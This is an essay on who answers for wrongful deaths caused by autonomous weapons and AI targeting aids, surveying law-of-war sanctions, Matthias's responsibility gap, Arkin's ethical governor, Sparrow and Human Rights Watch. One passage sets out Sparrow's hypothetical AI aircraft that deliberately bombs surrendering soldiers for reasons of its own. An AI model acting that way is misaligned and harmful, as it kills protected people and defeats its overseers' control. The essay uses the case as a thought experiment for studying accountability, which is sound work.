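# Sanctions for the misuse of military machines, and what follows when no one can be held responsible

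## Responsibility, accountability and sanctions in war

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. They must distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacks that would do civilians disproportionate harm, and take feasible precautions to protect them. States enforce these rules largely by punishing the people who break them, which works only if investigators can find someone at fault. Governments at the United Nations have been discussing weapons that pick their own targets since 2013, and part of the dispute is whether this method of enforcement still works for such weapons. Critics fear a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Others answer that the law already applies to the people who deploy the machine, or that states and companies should pay for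 the harm. Both sides use the word "responsible" in several senses, and much of the dispute depends on which one they mean.

### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

Suppose a gun crew fires at an enemy trench, but the shell falls short because of a faulty charge, hits a farmhouse and kills a family. The crew caused the deaths, but few people would blame its members if they had checked their ammunition and aimed carefully, because moral blame requires some fault, such as malice or carelessness. The fault may lie with a factory inspector who passed the batch of charges without testing it.

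Legal liability depends on whether a court can attach consequences to someone under an existing rule, and it does not always coincide with blame. The manufacturer may owe damages for a defective product without being blameworthy, under a national law that makes the owner's state of mind irrelevant. A soldier who hoped the family would die, but did nothing to bring it about, deserves blame and has committed no crime. The battery's commander may be accountable for the incident, which means having to explain it to a board of inquiry, without being blameworthy or liable.

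The definition of accountability that best fits this debate comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens's study of the European Union. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, a person or body that can judge the actor. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences". Bovens had commissioners and agencies in mind, but the definition also fits armed forces easily enough, where the actor can be a pilot, a general or a whole ministry, and the forum a superior officer, a court-martial or a parliament. Openness alone does not meet this definition, since an air force can post footage of its strikes online without having to answer to anyone.

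The last part of the definition concerns possible consequences, including sanctions. Some scholars held that reporting and debate were enough for accountability. Bovens disagreed because he thought the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from providing information without any commitment. The sanction need not be imposed, so an officer acquitted by a court-martial has still been accountable to it. Bovens used "consequences" in the definition because "sanction" sounds formal and legal and would exclude bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish but can still obtain redress. On his account, consequences include a minister's resignation and an uncomfortable appearance before television cameras.

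A sanction for military misconduct is a penalty, such as a reprimand, dismissal, prison, or damages that a state or company must pay. Accountability is broader, and its parts can vary independently, as *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out. An inquiry can get a detailed explanation from a squadron and end without any penalty, and a commander can dismiss a subordinate without hearing an explanation.

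### Why the law of war punishes individuals

Before the Second World War, the prevailing doctrine was that international law gave rights and duties only to states. People who had committed atrocities also had two complementary defences. A soldier could say that he had followed orders, and the official who gave the orders could say that he had acted for the state.

The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which the victorious Allies set up in 1945 to try leading Nazis, rejected both defences. Its judges reasoned that men, not abstract entities, commit international crimes, and that international law could be enforced "only by punishing individuals who commit such crimes". On 1 October 1946 they sentenced twelve defendants to death and seven to prison, for terms from ten years to life. The UN General Assembly affirmed the tribunal's principles that December. In *Affirmation of the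 Principles of International Law*, a commentary for the UN, Antonio Cassese concluded that the principles are now widely accepted as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. He thought it debatable whether they already had that status in 1950, when a UN commission of lawyers wrote them out.

States have since softened the rule on orders. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, allows a soldier on trial for a war crime to plead superior orders as a defence if he had a legal duty to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. The defence is never available for genocide or crimes against humanity.

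In 1949 states turned the Nuremberg reasoning into a standing duty. Under Article 146 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians, each state must pass any laws needed to provide "effective penal sanctions" for people who commit or order a grave breach. It must also search for suspects of any nationality and either try them or hand them to another state that has made out a case against them. Grave breaches include wilful killing, torture and wilfully causing great suffering, and a 1977 treaty added certain unlawful attacks. The other three Geneva Conventions contain parallel articles, and every state is now a party to the Conventions, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians* notes. A legal commentary on the parallel article in the Third Convention, *Article 129* (2021), calls the system a remarkable innovation for its time.

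The present duty goes further than the 1949 text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, set it out in a factsheet, *Penal Repression of Serious Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2026). National laws on grave breaches must also cover people who failed to prevent one when they had a legal duty to do so. Under customary law, states must investigate war crimes that their own nationals or forces may have committed in civil or international wars, and prosecutions have no time limit.

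A state can respond to less serious violations with milder measures. The ICRC's casebook lists inquiries among them, and an older ICRC factsheet mentions military regulations and administrative orders. The factsheet calls criminal legislation the most appropriate and effective way to deal with serious violations, but a state's legal duty to prosecute a grave breach applies even if the trial will deter nobody.

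### Guilt, command and the state

Many civilian deaths in war involve no breach of the law. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives the rule of proportionality as an example. The rule forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. If nobody could have expected the harm, the attack does not breach that rule, however bad the outcome. Other attacks breach the law of war but are not crimes, because only serious violations count as war crimes. A civilian death may therefore be lawful, a breach for which a state must answer, or a crime for which a person can also go to prison.

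The *mental element* of a crime is the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a prosecutor must prove to convict someone. The International Criminal Court applies a high standard by default, requiring that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) can ever be enough for a war crime.

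*Command responsibility* is a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, it applies to a military commander who had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps within his power. Ordering a crime is a separate and simpler ground for a commander's guilt.

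*State responsibility* is a state's duty to answer for breaches of international law by its forces and to make reparation for them. It requires a breach and conduct legally attributable to the state. As Bo and colleagues explain, it does not require proof that any individual was at fault, unless the particular rule makes fault part of the breach. State responsibility exists alongside individual responsibility, so a state may owe reparation for an attack that leads to no conviction, and a soldier's conviction does not release the state.

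### Which sanctions exist, and for whom

The lighter sanctions for soldiers are disciplinary. A superior can reprimand them, cut their pay, reduce their rank or start dismissal proceedings, often without a trial. Courts-martial and civilian courts can send them to prison. The International Criminal Court can impose up to 30 years in prison, or life in cases of extreme gravity. It can add a fine and order the convicted person to forfeit anything gained from the crime and to pay reparations to victims. But it takes a case only when the state with jurisdiction is unwilling or unable to pursue it.

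Commanders face all of this, and a government can also relieve them of command or end their careers without a trial, solely because it has lost confidence in them. Their civilian superiors can lose office.

Companies are harder to prosecute. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so it cannot try an arms company, although it could try an executive who supplied the means for a crime in order to facilitate it. National law can go further. The ICRC records that states that have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention must make violations punishable for "legal persons", which include companies. In many countries victims can also sue a company for damages, though governments and their contractors often have defences that ordinary businesses lack.

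No one can imprison a state, but a state that has breached the law of war must stop any continuing breach, give assurances against repetition where circumstances call for them, and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation is meant to repair harm and carries less condemnation than a criminal sentence, but it also burdens the state, so it is a sanction in the broad sense. Under the general rules that Bo and colleagues summarise, other states invoke this responsibility, so a bereaved family will usually need a government to take up its claim.

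### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun. Once a commander switches it on, it picks out and fires at anything that moves within a set area. The commander can switch it off again, but it is still autonomous because, while running, it shoots without anyone's approval. The definition does not depend on how advanced the software is. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, and a drone whose remote pilot makes every targeting decision is not autonomous, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

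Governments took years to get near a shared definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contains wording on which the UN expert group had provisionally agreed, and it likewise centres on the capacity to identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group's chair clarified that a system still counts as autonomous if attack planners give it only a category of target and it works out which objects in that category to strike. The chair distinguished this from planners picking out a specific group of targets themselves, such as one enemy formation. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November the states in the underlying weapons convention agreed to two more years of work but did not open negotiations on binding rules. The existing law of war applies to these weapons in the meantime.

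A *decision-support system* is software that proposes, ranks or checks targets while a person still orders the attack. For example, a program might search drone video and intercepted calls and give an officer a list of twenty buildings, ranked by how likely each is to hold rockets. The officer then chooses a building and orders a strike.

Both cases raise the question of who answers for a wrongful death, but for different reasons. With the sentry gun, the last human decision came early. The person who switched it on may not have known whom it would shoot, or when, and designers, programmers and purchasing officials had already determined much of its behaviour. With the list of buildings, a person decides right before the strike, but that decision may involve little judgment. *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021), a paper for a Dutch government advisory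 committee, describes a soldier who must accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation to attack. The soldier has little time and little information that a human can use, while the recommendation may rest on millions of data points. The paper also cites research on automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a system too much and follow its recommendations. It discusses autonomous weapons together with other military uses of AI, and the difficulty is at least as clear where the officer's approval is the only safeguard.

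States in the expert group agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but they did not specify which humans. Boutin's candidates include operators, commanders and developers, as well as companies and the state, and more than one of them may be responsible for the same attack.

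## The argument that responsible use needs sanctions and an identifiable person

After a wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon, an investigator may have a long list of people to question, from the programmers to the commander who switched it on. One argument about military machines concerns the cases in which none of them turns out to be at fault. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who use military machines have interests that pull against restraint, such as winning quickly and protecting their own troops.
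2. Good will alone does not reliably overcome these interests.
3. The prospect of a sanction helps to overcome them.
4. A sanction needs an identifiable person who is at fault.
5. Some uses of machines lead to wrongful deaths without leaving any such person.
6. Those uses therefore lack something that responsible use needs.

Much of this argument comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. In 2004 he argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible, and in 2011 he argued that the people who design and operate war robots have conflicting interests. The part about sanctions comes from an older view of punishment, which campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons also use.

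Two steps in the argument look doubtful. The claim that a sanction needs a guilty person holds only for punishment, since a state that pays damages has suffered a sanction in the broad sense. The argument also concludes that responsible use needs sanctions, although its premises are only that sanctions help.

### How a learning machine can leave nobody responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts, being able to decide freely, and having suitable alternatives to choose from. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. The manufacturer specifies in it how the machine will behave, and an operator who switches the machine on accepts responsibility for that behaviour. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible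 instead. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame for the fire unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is to blame.

Some accidents already leave nobody responsible. Matthias imagined a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. In a sandstorm, the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. In a second version of the example, the vehicle steers itself. It chooses its route using stored pictures of the ground it has crossed and estimates of how difficult each stretch was. When this vehicle falls into a hole, no command from the technician caused the fall. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered after landing.

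Matthias defined the responsibility gap as a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to assume responsibility. Holding the operator or manufacturer responsible for these actions would conflict with our sense of justice.

Matthias argues that programmers have gradually lost control. In a conventional program, they write every instruction and can find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules, so engineers can only test how it behaves. A reinforcement learning system improves by trial and error, in his account while it is already in use, and mistakes are part of how it works. He gave the example of a lift system in a ninety-floor tower, which must adapt when a conference fills floor 34 for a week and again when it ends. The system may one day leave an executive waiting for half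 an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Its makers may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible figure, but they could not have predicted that delay.

For this reason Matthias thought that statistics could not settle who is responsible. His conclusion seems too hasty for weapons. A gunner cannot know where each shell will land either, but he knows how widely shells usually scatter, so a court can ask whether it was reasonable to fire them so close to a village. A court could use a machine's tested error rate in the same way. This is hardest when the software keeps changing in the field, because earlier tests may no longer describe it. If engineers freeze the software before deployment, the tests remain a fair guide to its behaviour in similar conditions, even if nobody understands its inner workings.

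Other critics go further and base responsibility on the decision to activate the weapon. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) holds that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon has the relevant control, because he could have left it off. Since he also knows that it will operate on its own and may make errors, he is open to blame when it kills the wrong person. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, reject a similar proposal. They point out that a traveller who knows criminals might attack him on holiday is not responsible for an attack if he takes due care. The comparison is imperfect, since the traveller risks mainly his own safety and the commander risks other people's. Still, foreseeing a possible harm is not enough for fault. A careful driver knows that a child may run into the road, but we blame the driver only if the risk was unreasonable.

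In 2004 Matthias thought it was unrealistic to give up learning machines, because tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis had become too complex for simpler programs. His examples were mostly civilian, and he mentioned missile targeting only in passing. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea of a responsibility gap to autonomous weapons in arguing against their use.

### Why good will may not be enough

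Matthias made the point about interests when criticising Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who wanted to build moral limits into armed robots. Arkin was convinced that robots could behave better than human soldiers, though he did not expect them to behave perfectly. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier might shoot. Engineers can also leave out the emotions that affect a soldier's judgement.

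Arkin called his proposed safeguard an "ethical governor". Sharkey (2017) explains in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* that this software checks each attack the robot's planning system proposes. The governor compares the attack with stored versions of the law of war and of the rules of engagement, a military's own instructions on when its forces may shoot, and blocks attacks that do not conform. It also consults a table of how much civilian damage is acceptable, based on how necessary the military considers the target. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan write in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* that when the governor intervenes, it notifies the planning system and warns the operator of a possible violation. Arkin tested the design in simulated missions.

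The name recalls the governor on a steam engine, which reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast. The engine's owner wants a steady speed, so he has no reason to defeat the device. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), Matthias argued that the comparison is misleading because the robot's designer or operator, unlike the engine's owner, has a fundamental conflict of interest. This conflict makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. Matthias also thought that Arkin had neglected the role of conscience and dissent in morality, and he warned that experiments with such software could settle ethical questions on the battlefield without public scrutiny or democratic control.

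A year later, Matthias described the military's interests more concretely in a German interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*. He argued that impartial moral rules would sometimes favour the enemy, so armed forces that program their own robots will choose an interpretation that favours their own side. He said they have no interest in whether the moral software really works. Rules of engagement come from a secret circle of military officials whom nobody can afterwards identify or call to account, and only a few developers know what the program will do in an emergency. Sharkey reports his further objection that the military can adjust or override the governor when it considers the military need great enough. Matthias therefore thought "ethical advisor" was a better name for it.

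He overstated the conflict. Armed forces have their own reasons for restraint, because careless fire can kill their troops, waste ammunition and alienate allies. But the argument requires only that the interests of users and civilians sometimes diverge, which is hard to deny. Arkin's design removes the frightened soldier from the decision, but the people who fill in the table of acceptable damage still want to win. They are also unlikely to want a robot that resists them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (2024) argues that armies want machines that extend their will, and that even countries with the highest legal standards would probably reject a weapon able to refuse orders.

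Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that the code should be open to public inspection and have democratic approval, and that independent outsiders should design the moral software. He doubted that these conditions would ever be met in practice, and he favoured an international ban on building and using war robots. He did not conclude that someone must face punishment. A conflict of interests shows a need for sanctions only if the threat of a penalty changes what people with those interests do.

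### Missing fault and missing evidence

A sanction can fail because nobody was at fault, or because nobody can tell who was. In Matthias's cases, it may be clear who programmed the lifts and who switched them on, but each of them acted properly. The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a little to a harm. Several of them may well have been careless, but investigators cannot establish whose carelessness mattered, or how much.

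*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) attributes responsibility gaps to a lack of control. It traces the problem of many hands to business ethics, where a company causes harm but no individual is clearly responsible. According to the paper, AI programs working together can create the same problem, because the result may depend on a user's request, standing instructions, and what the programs pass to one another.

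A strike planned with military software could involve just as many contributions. Suppose an analyst working from an old photograph labels a school as a barracks. A developer has set the threshold for a match too low, and a data officer has not updated the map. A lawyer approves the target list after a quick look, and a commander orders the attack without asking how old the data are. Each could say that someone else should have caught the mistake.

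Oimann (2023) surveys the philosophical debate in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* and writes that scholars disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist partly because they confuse the two problems. She also distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, an engineer deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians, or an operator uses it for an unlawful attack, and the guilty person has used the machine as a tool. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although no one intended it or was careless. The bombed school could look like a hard case to an outsider because the evidence is poor, but five people were careless.

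The difference matters for deterrence. If all five took proper care, there was no carelessness to discourage, and punishing any of them would be unjust. But if they were careless and escaped punishment because nobody could determine each person's share of the blame, others in their position have less reason to check the map.

### What sanctions are for

Punishment has purposes besides deterrence. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard Law School clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, also mentions retribution, social condemnation and what victims are owed. The group contends that all of these are undermined when nobody is accountable. But not all of them depend on punishing an individual.

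Deterrence requires someone who can foresee the penalty and change course because of it. A company or a defence ministry can, because it has a budget to protect. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, think that even some AI programs could, if they counted criminal sanctions as a reason against an action, although nobody could meaningfully blame them. Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without a finding of fault would not deter. This objection seems too strong for a ministry that has to pay for every wrongful death, because the payments give it a reason to buy safer weapons. The objection is more plausible for an individual officer, who does not make the payments and may never see them.

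Retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did, is the purpose of sanctions that most clearly needs a guilty person. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke describe what the philosopher John Danaher called a retribution gap, in which we want to hold someone responsible but no one seems to be. Punishing a scapegoat might satisfy that desire, but it would not give anyone what they deserve. Some philosophers believe that organisations can deserve blame too, but a fine on a ministry falls largely on taxpayers who had nothing to do with the attack.

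Condemnation is a public judgement that an act was wrong. It requires a finding that someone or something did wrong, but this need not be an individual, since a court can pass such a judgement on a state. A scheme that pays all victims automatically would not provide that finding.

Victims may want to know why an attack happened, to hear someone admit that it was wrong, and to receive help in rebuilding their lives. A government can respond by holding an inquiry, apologising and paying compensation. Human Rights Watch says that punishing the guilty person also helps to avoid collective blame and promotes reconciliation. Survivors who know which officer ordered the attack have less reason to hate everyone from his country. A state apology is less effective at this because the state speaks for the whole country.

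### When the prospect of punishment deters

The economic theory of crime treats a possible offender as someone who weighs costs against gains. Let *p* be the chance that a careless person will be identified and punished, *s* the severity of the punishment, and *g* what the person gains by being careless, such as the time saved by skipping a check. If *s* and *g* are on the same scale, the threat deters carelessness when

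*p* × *s* > *g*

Suppose one officer is responsible for checking a target. Skipping the check is worth 2 to her, the punishment has a severity of 40, and the chance of punishment is 0.1. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is more than 2, so she has a reason to make the check. Now suppose her army divides the task among five people. The table shows three ways this could turn out.

| Who does the task | Gain for each person | Chance of punishment for each | Expected penalty for each | Does it deter? |
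|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 2 | 0.1 | 4 | Yes |
| Five people, each with the full gain | 2 | 0.02 | 0.8 | No |
| Five people who split the gain | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Five people who split the gain, with poor evidence | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.2 | No |

Dividing a task therefore weakens deterrence only when the chance of punishment falls faster than the gain. If five people each have a fifth of the gain and a fifth of the risk, each faces the same ratio of gain to risk as one officer did.

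Either pattern could occur in practice. If five people each skip a fifth of the checks, each saves about a fifth of the time. But some gains are not divided, as when a hasty strike destroys a rocket launcher that threatens their base. All five are then safer, and each may get full credit. Each person's chance of punishment can also fall to much less than a fifth of what one person acting alone would face, because prosecutors have to prove who did what. This is even harder if the machine's software keeps no record of what each person saw and approved.

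A government could try to make up for a low chance of punishment with harsher penalties. To outweigh a gain of 2 when the chance of punishment is 0.02, the severity would have to exceed 100. That is a very heavy penalty for a fifth of a mistake, and courts might hesitate to convict. Harsher penalties also can't deter misuse if the chance of punishment is zero.

The formula also applies only if careful people are safe from punishment. If they are not, their incentive to take care depends on how much it lowers their risk. Suppose a tribunal cannot distinguish bad luck from carelessness, so that a careful officer has a 0.08 chance of punishment and a careless one has a 0.1 chance. Taking care reduces her expected penalty by only (0.1 − 0.08) × 40 = 0.8, which is less than the 2 she gains by skipping the check. Punishing whoever stood closest to the machine would give officers a reason to avoid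 the job but little reason to do it carefully.

The best deterrence argument for requiring a person at fault is that penalties encourage care only if they depend on something care can change. Care can reduce fault, but it can also reduce the number of deaths, so a state that pays for every wrongful death still gains by being careful. Whether soldiers in combat weigh penalties this way is an empirical question.

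### Whether responsible use needs a sanction

Matthias himself told Reisener and Lehr about Germans who refused orders under the Third Reich and saved lives. The penalties of that time were for refusing orders, so these Germans acted responsibly in spite of them. An individual can clearly use force responsibly, or refuse to use it, without fear of being punished for misusing it.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that a general with 50,000 soldiers cannot rely on conscience alone to make them all behave well. But an army can guard against misuse without punishment, by training its operators, limiting where a weapon can fire, or letting outsiders inspect it. Matthias noted that five years in prison do not necessarily make an offender a better person, whereas reprogramming a machine can reliably prevent a particular malfunction from recurring. The conclusion about conduct should therefore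 be the weaker one that when no one can be punished, a military loses one safeguard against carelessness and has to find others.

An army that replaces soldiers with machines may already have lost another safeguard. In *Dignity and Dissent in Humans and Non-humans* (2020), Matthias pointed out that two soldiers can agree on all the facts about a target, and one can still refuse to shoot because he thinks it wrong. A machine that only follows its programmed rules cannot refuse on moral grounds. With fewer people who might object, more depends on the conduct of those who remain.

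A harder objection concerns whether it was reasonable to deploy a machine with that risk of error. If it was unreasonable, someone may be at fault after all. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law takes a similar view of AI agents, and suggests punishing only the humans who delegate to them carelessly or fail to build in a mechanism for obeying the law. If deployment was reasonable, the death looks more like an accident, and there was no misconduct to deter. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke report that the philosophers Hindriks and Veluwenkamp accept this conclusion when the risk is low enough to tolerate. They object that an employee who makes few mistakes still has to answer for a moral wrong. But the employee in that example has done something wrong, unlike anyone in a true hard case.

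The objection does not defeat the argument, because fault can exist without being provable or punishable. A commander may know that the machine is unreliable and that no investigator will be able to show he knew. He may even prefer the machine for that reason. Deterrence fails in such cases even though there is much carelessness to deter. But these failures come from missing evidence or inadequate law, and better records or new offences might correct them. The gap that Matthias described, in which nobody did anything wrong, would remain. The main loss there is to retribution and to victims who want a culprit.

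One could also defend the conclusion without any claim about deterrence, by arguing that being open to sanctions is part of what responsible use means. Bovens included possible consequences in his definition of accountability, and Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke hold that nobody should be free to act in society without being open to blame or punishment for violating the rights of others. On this view, using a weapon with a perfect record would still be irresponsible if nobody had to answer for it.

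This defence changes the meaning of "responsible". A diplomat who always drives carefully is a responsible driver in the ordinary sense, even though the local courts cannot fine her. Her lack of accountability to those courts is a separate complaint, though it can be a serious one. If responsible use means accountable use, the conclusion follows almost by definition, and the premises about interests and good will are unnecessary. But the conclusion then gives no reason to expect more civilian deaths, and it does not show that the weapons must be given up. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke infer from their own principle that a machine acts only under its user's right to act, so the user has to answer for what it does.

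## The view that such weapons should not be used

If a machine can kill people wrongfully and leave nobody who deserves punishment, one response is not to use it. Sparrow (2007) gave an influential argument for this view in *Killer Robots*. He asked whom a court should try if a robot did something that would normally count as a war crime, and he found nobody the court could fairly convict.

### An aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

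Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. Sparrow supposes that the aircraft has reasons, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or a desire to avenge robots that the enemy has destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge.

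These details rule out an ordinary malfunction. When a bomb's guidance fails, investigators can look for a careless technician or conclude that the deaths were an accident. Sparrow wanted a case that resembles a crime in every respect except that no human decided to commit it.

The argument assumes that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held morally and legally responsible for the people killed. Sparrow defended this condition mainly by appealing to respect. An army that kills enemies without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin", he wrote, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He added that the rules of war presuppose responsible people, since someone has to obey a rule against attacking civilians. He also mentioned sanctions, saying that prosecutors cannot try the people responsible for war crimes if nobody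 can identify them. He expected this to have disastrous consequences for how armies fight, but he gave that prediction one sentence and no evidence.

A weapon violates Sparrow's condition only if its nature makes it "typically impossible" to identify or hold individuals responsible for the casualties it causes. He thought a war could still be just if some deaths went unexplained or resulted from accidents for which nobody could fairly be blamed. He considered anti-personnel mines immoral partly because the soldier who buries a mine does not decide who will step on it, so nobody takes responsibility for the choice of victim.

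### Programmers, commanders and child soldiers

Blaming the programmers would be fair only if they had been negligent, and Sparrow gave two reasons why they might not have been. They may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and whoever sends it into battle anyway then takes on the responsibility. More importantly, as Matthias had also argued, the programmers of a learning machine cannot predict everything it will do. Sparrow compared blaming them for actions they could not predict to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

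The officer who ordered the machine into action is a more promising candidate for responsibility. Armed forces favoured holding him responsible, which matches how we treat artillery. A battery commander knows that some shells will miss, and he is held responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow accepted that if a machine's autonomy meant only that its behaviour was hard to predict, the comparison with artillery might be close enough. But armies want smart weapons because they expect them to be more accurate than dumb ones, so he thought autonomy must involve something else. An autonomous machine chooses its own targets, and its orders influence the choice without determining it. The more it decides for itself, the greater the risk of punishing an officer for a decision he did not control, until it is no longer fair to hold him responsible.

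Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the idea that such a machine "could" disobey, though he admitted that the sense in which it could remained somewhat mysterious. Officers already command soldiers whose choices they do not determine, but this leaves no gap in responsibility because a soldier who bombs a surrendering column can stand trial. In Sparrow's view, putting a robot on trial would serve no purpose because punishment has to make the offender suffer.

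This raises the question of how a machine can be independent enough to excuse its commander but not enough to take the blame itself. Sparrow answered by comparing such machines to child soldiers. Children make many of their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. This lack of responsibility is a bigger problem than their unreliability, since a child assassin might be a surer way of killing a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. When child armies fought in Angola and Liberia, he wrote, nobody was in control, and nobody was responsible for the civilians they killed. He expected robots to reach the same intermediate condition and stay in it for the foreseeable future.

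The claim about commanders must be very strong to meet Sparrow's own threshold. A machine might kill ninety-nine enemy fighters, as its commander intended, and one prisoner. If the commander can answer for the ninety-nine, then it is not typically impossible to find someone responsible for the weapon's casualties, and the weapon passes the test. Sparrow did say that if machines really choose their own targets, we cannot hold the officer responsible for the deaths that follow. That is hard to believe about the ninety-nine, since a general who orders an assault answers for the enemy dead even though each rifleman picked his own targets. A defender of the argument would do better to apply the test only to wrongful deaths.

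Sparrow thought such killings could be punished only if the state made the commanding officer answer for whatever the machine does. The state would then sometimes punish an officer for something he could not control. If it refused to do that, nobody would answer to the victims. Sparrow thought it unethical to deploy the weapons because using them is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer.

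This conclusion is about fairness and has little bearing on deterrence. An army that always punished the officer would have a sanction and an identifiable person to impose it on. Officers might well be more careful about when and where they released the machine, provided that such care made wrongful killings less likely, but the army could not honestly tell the victims' families that the officer deserved his sentence.

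### Human Rights Watch's case for a ban

Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion on legal grounds in its 2015 report on "fully autonomous weapons", which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The organisation thought that none existed at the time, although it regarded missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome as precursors.

The group began with states' duties to prosecute war crimes and give victims a remedy. It argued that a robot's attack on civilians could leave nobody whose punishment would deter others or do justice to the victims. The robot has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime, and the people behind it may neither have intended the attack nor foreseen it. The group argued that the rules on command responsibility would rarely allow commanders to be held responsible instead, and that compensation could not replace punishment. It therefore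 recommended that states prohibit the development, production and use of these weapons, by treaty and in national law.

Human Rights Watch accepted that an operator who deployed a robot in order to kill civilians would be guilty of a crime, and that it would be fairly easy to hold the state responsible. That leaves killings that no human being intended or foresaw. The law of war already tolerates many of those, as when a faulty charge drops a shell on a farmhouse. Human Rights Watch would answer that until now a human being has always selected the target, and that if a robot picked out civilians and shot them, there would be no murderer to try, as there would be if a soldier did it.

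Human Rights Watch argued for banning autonomous weapons completely instead of restricting them to places without civilians. It cited cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Their defenders used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in a desert, but even generally responsible armies later used them widely in populated areas. Human Rights Watch expected the same of autonomous weapons once armies had them. It also argued that a complete ban would be easier to enforce and would stigmatise the weapons even among states that did not sign.

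The history of landmines gives this last claim some support. The United States never ratified the treaty banning them, but over time it stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Still, a landmine is easy to recognise, while an inspector looking at a drone may be unable to tell whether its software waits for human approval.

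Human Rights Watch has since changed its proposal. Its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons under rules that keep humans in control. The first prohibition covers roughly what the group called fully autonomous weapons ten years earlier. The report justifies the second mainly on grounds of dignity and discrimination, since these weapons would identify people by proxies such as weight, heat or sound.

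The 2025 report treats accountability as part of the right to a remedy. Like Matthias, it stresses that learning systems are opaque to the people who use them. It also warns that making programmers liable could encourage recklessness, because operators might send the weapons into more dangerous situations if they expected someone else to be blamed.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, extends the group's earlier claim to software that only advises. It argues that military AI creates an accountability gap even when a person orders the attack, and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. This demand is much broader than the one in 2015, and it rests only partly on accountability. Most of the briefing concerns poor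 testing, the speed of attacks and the loss of human judgement.

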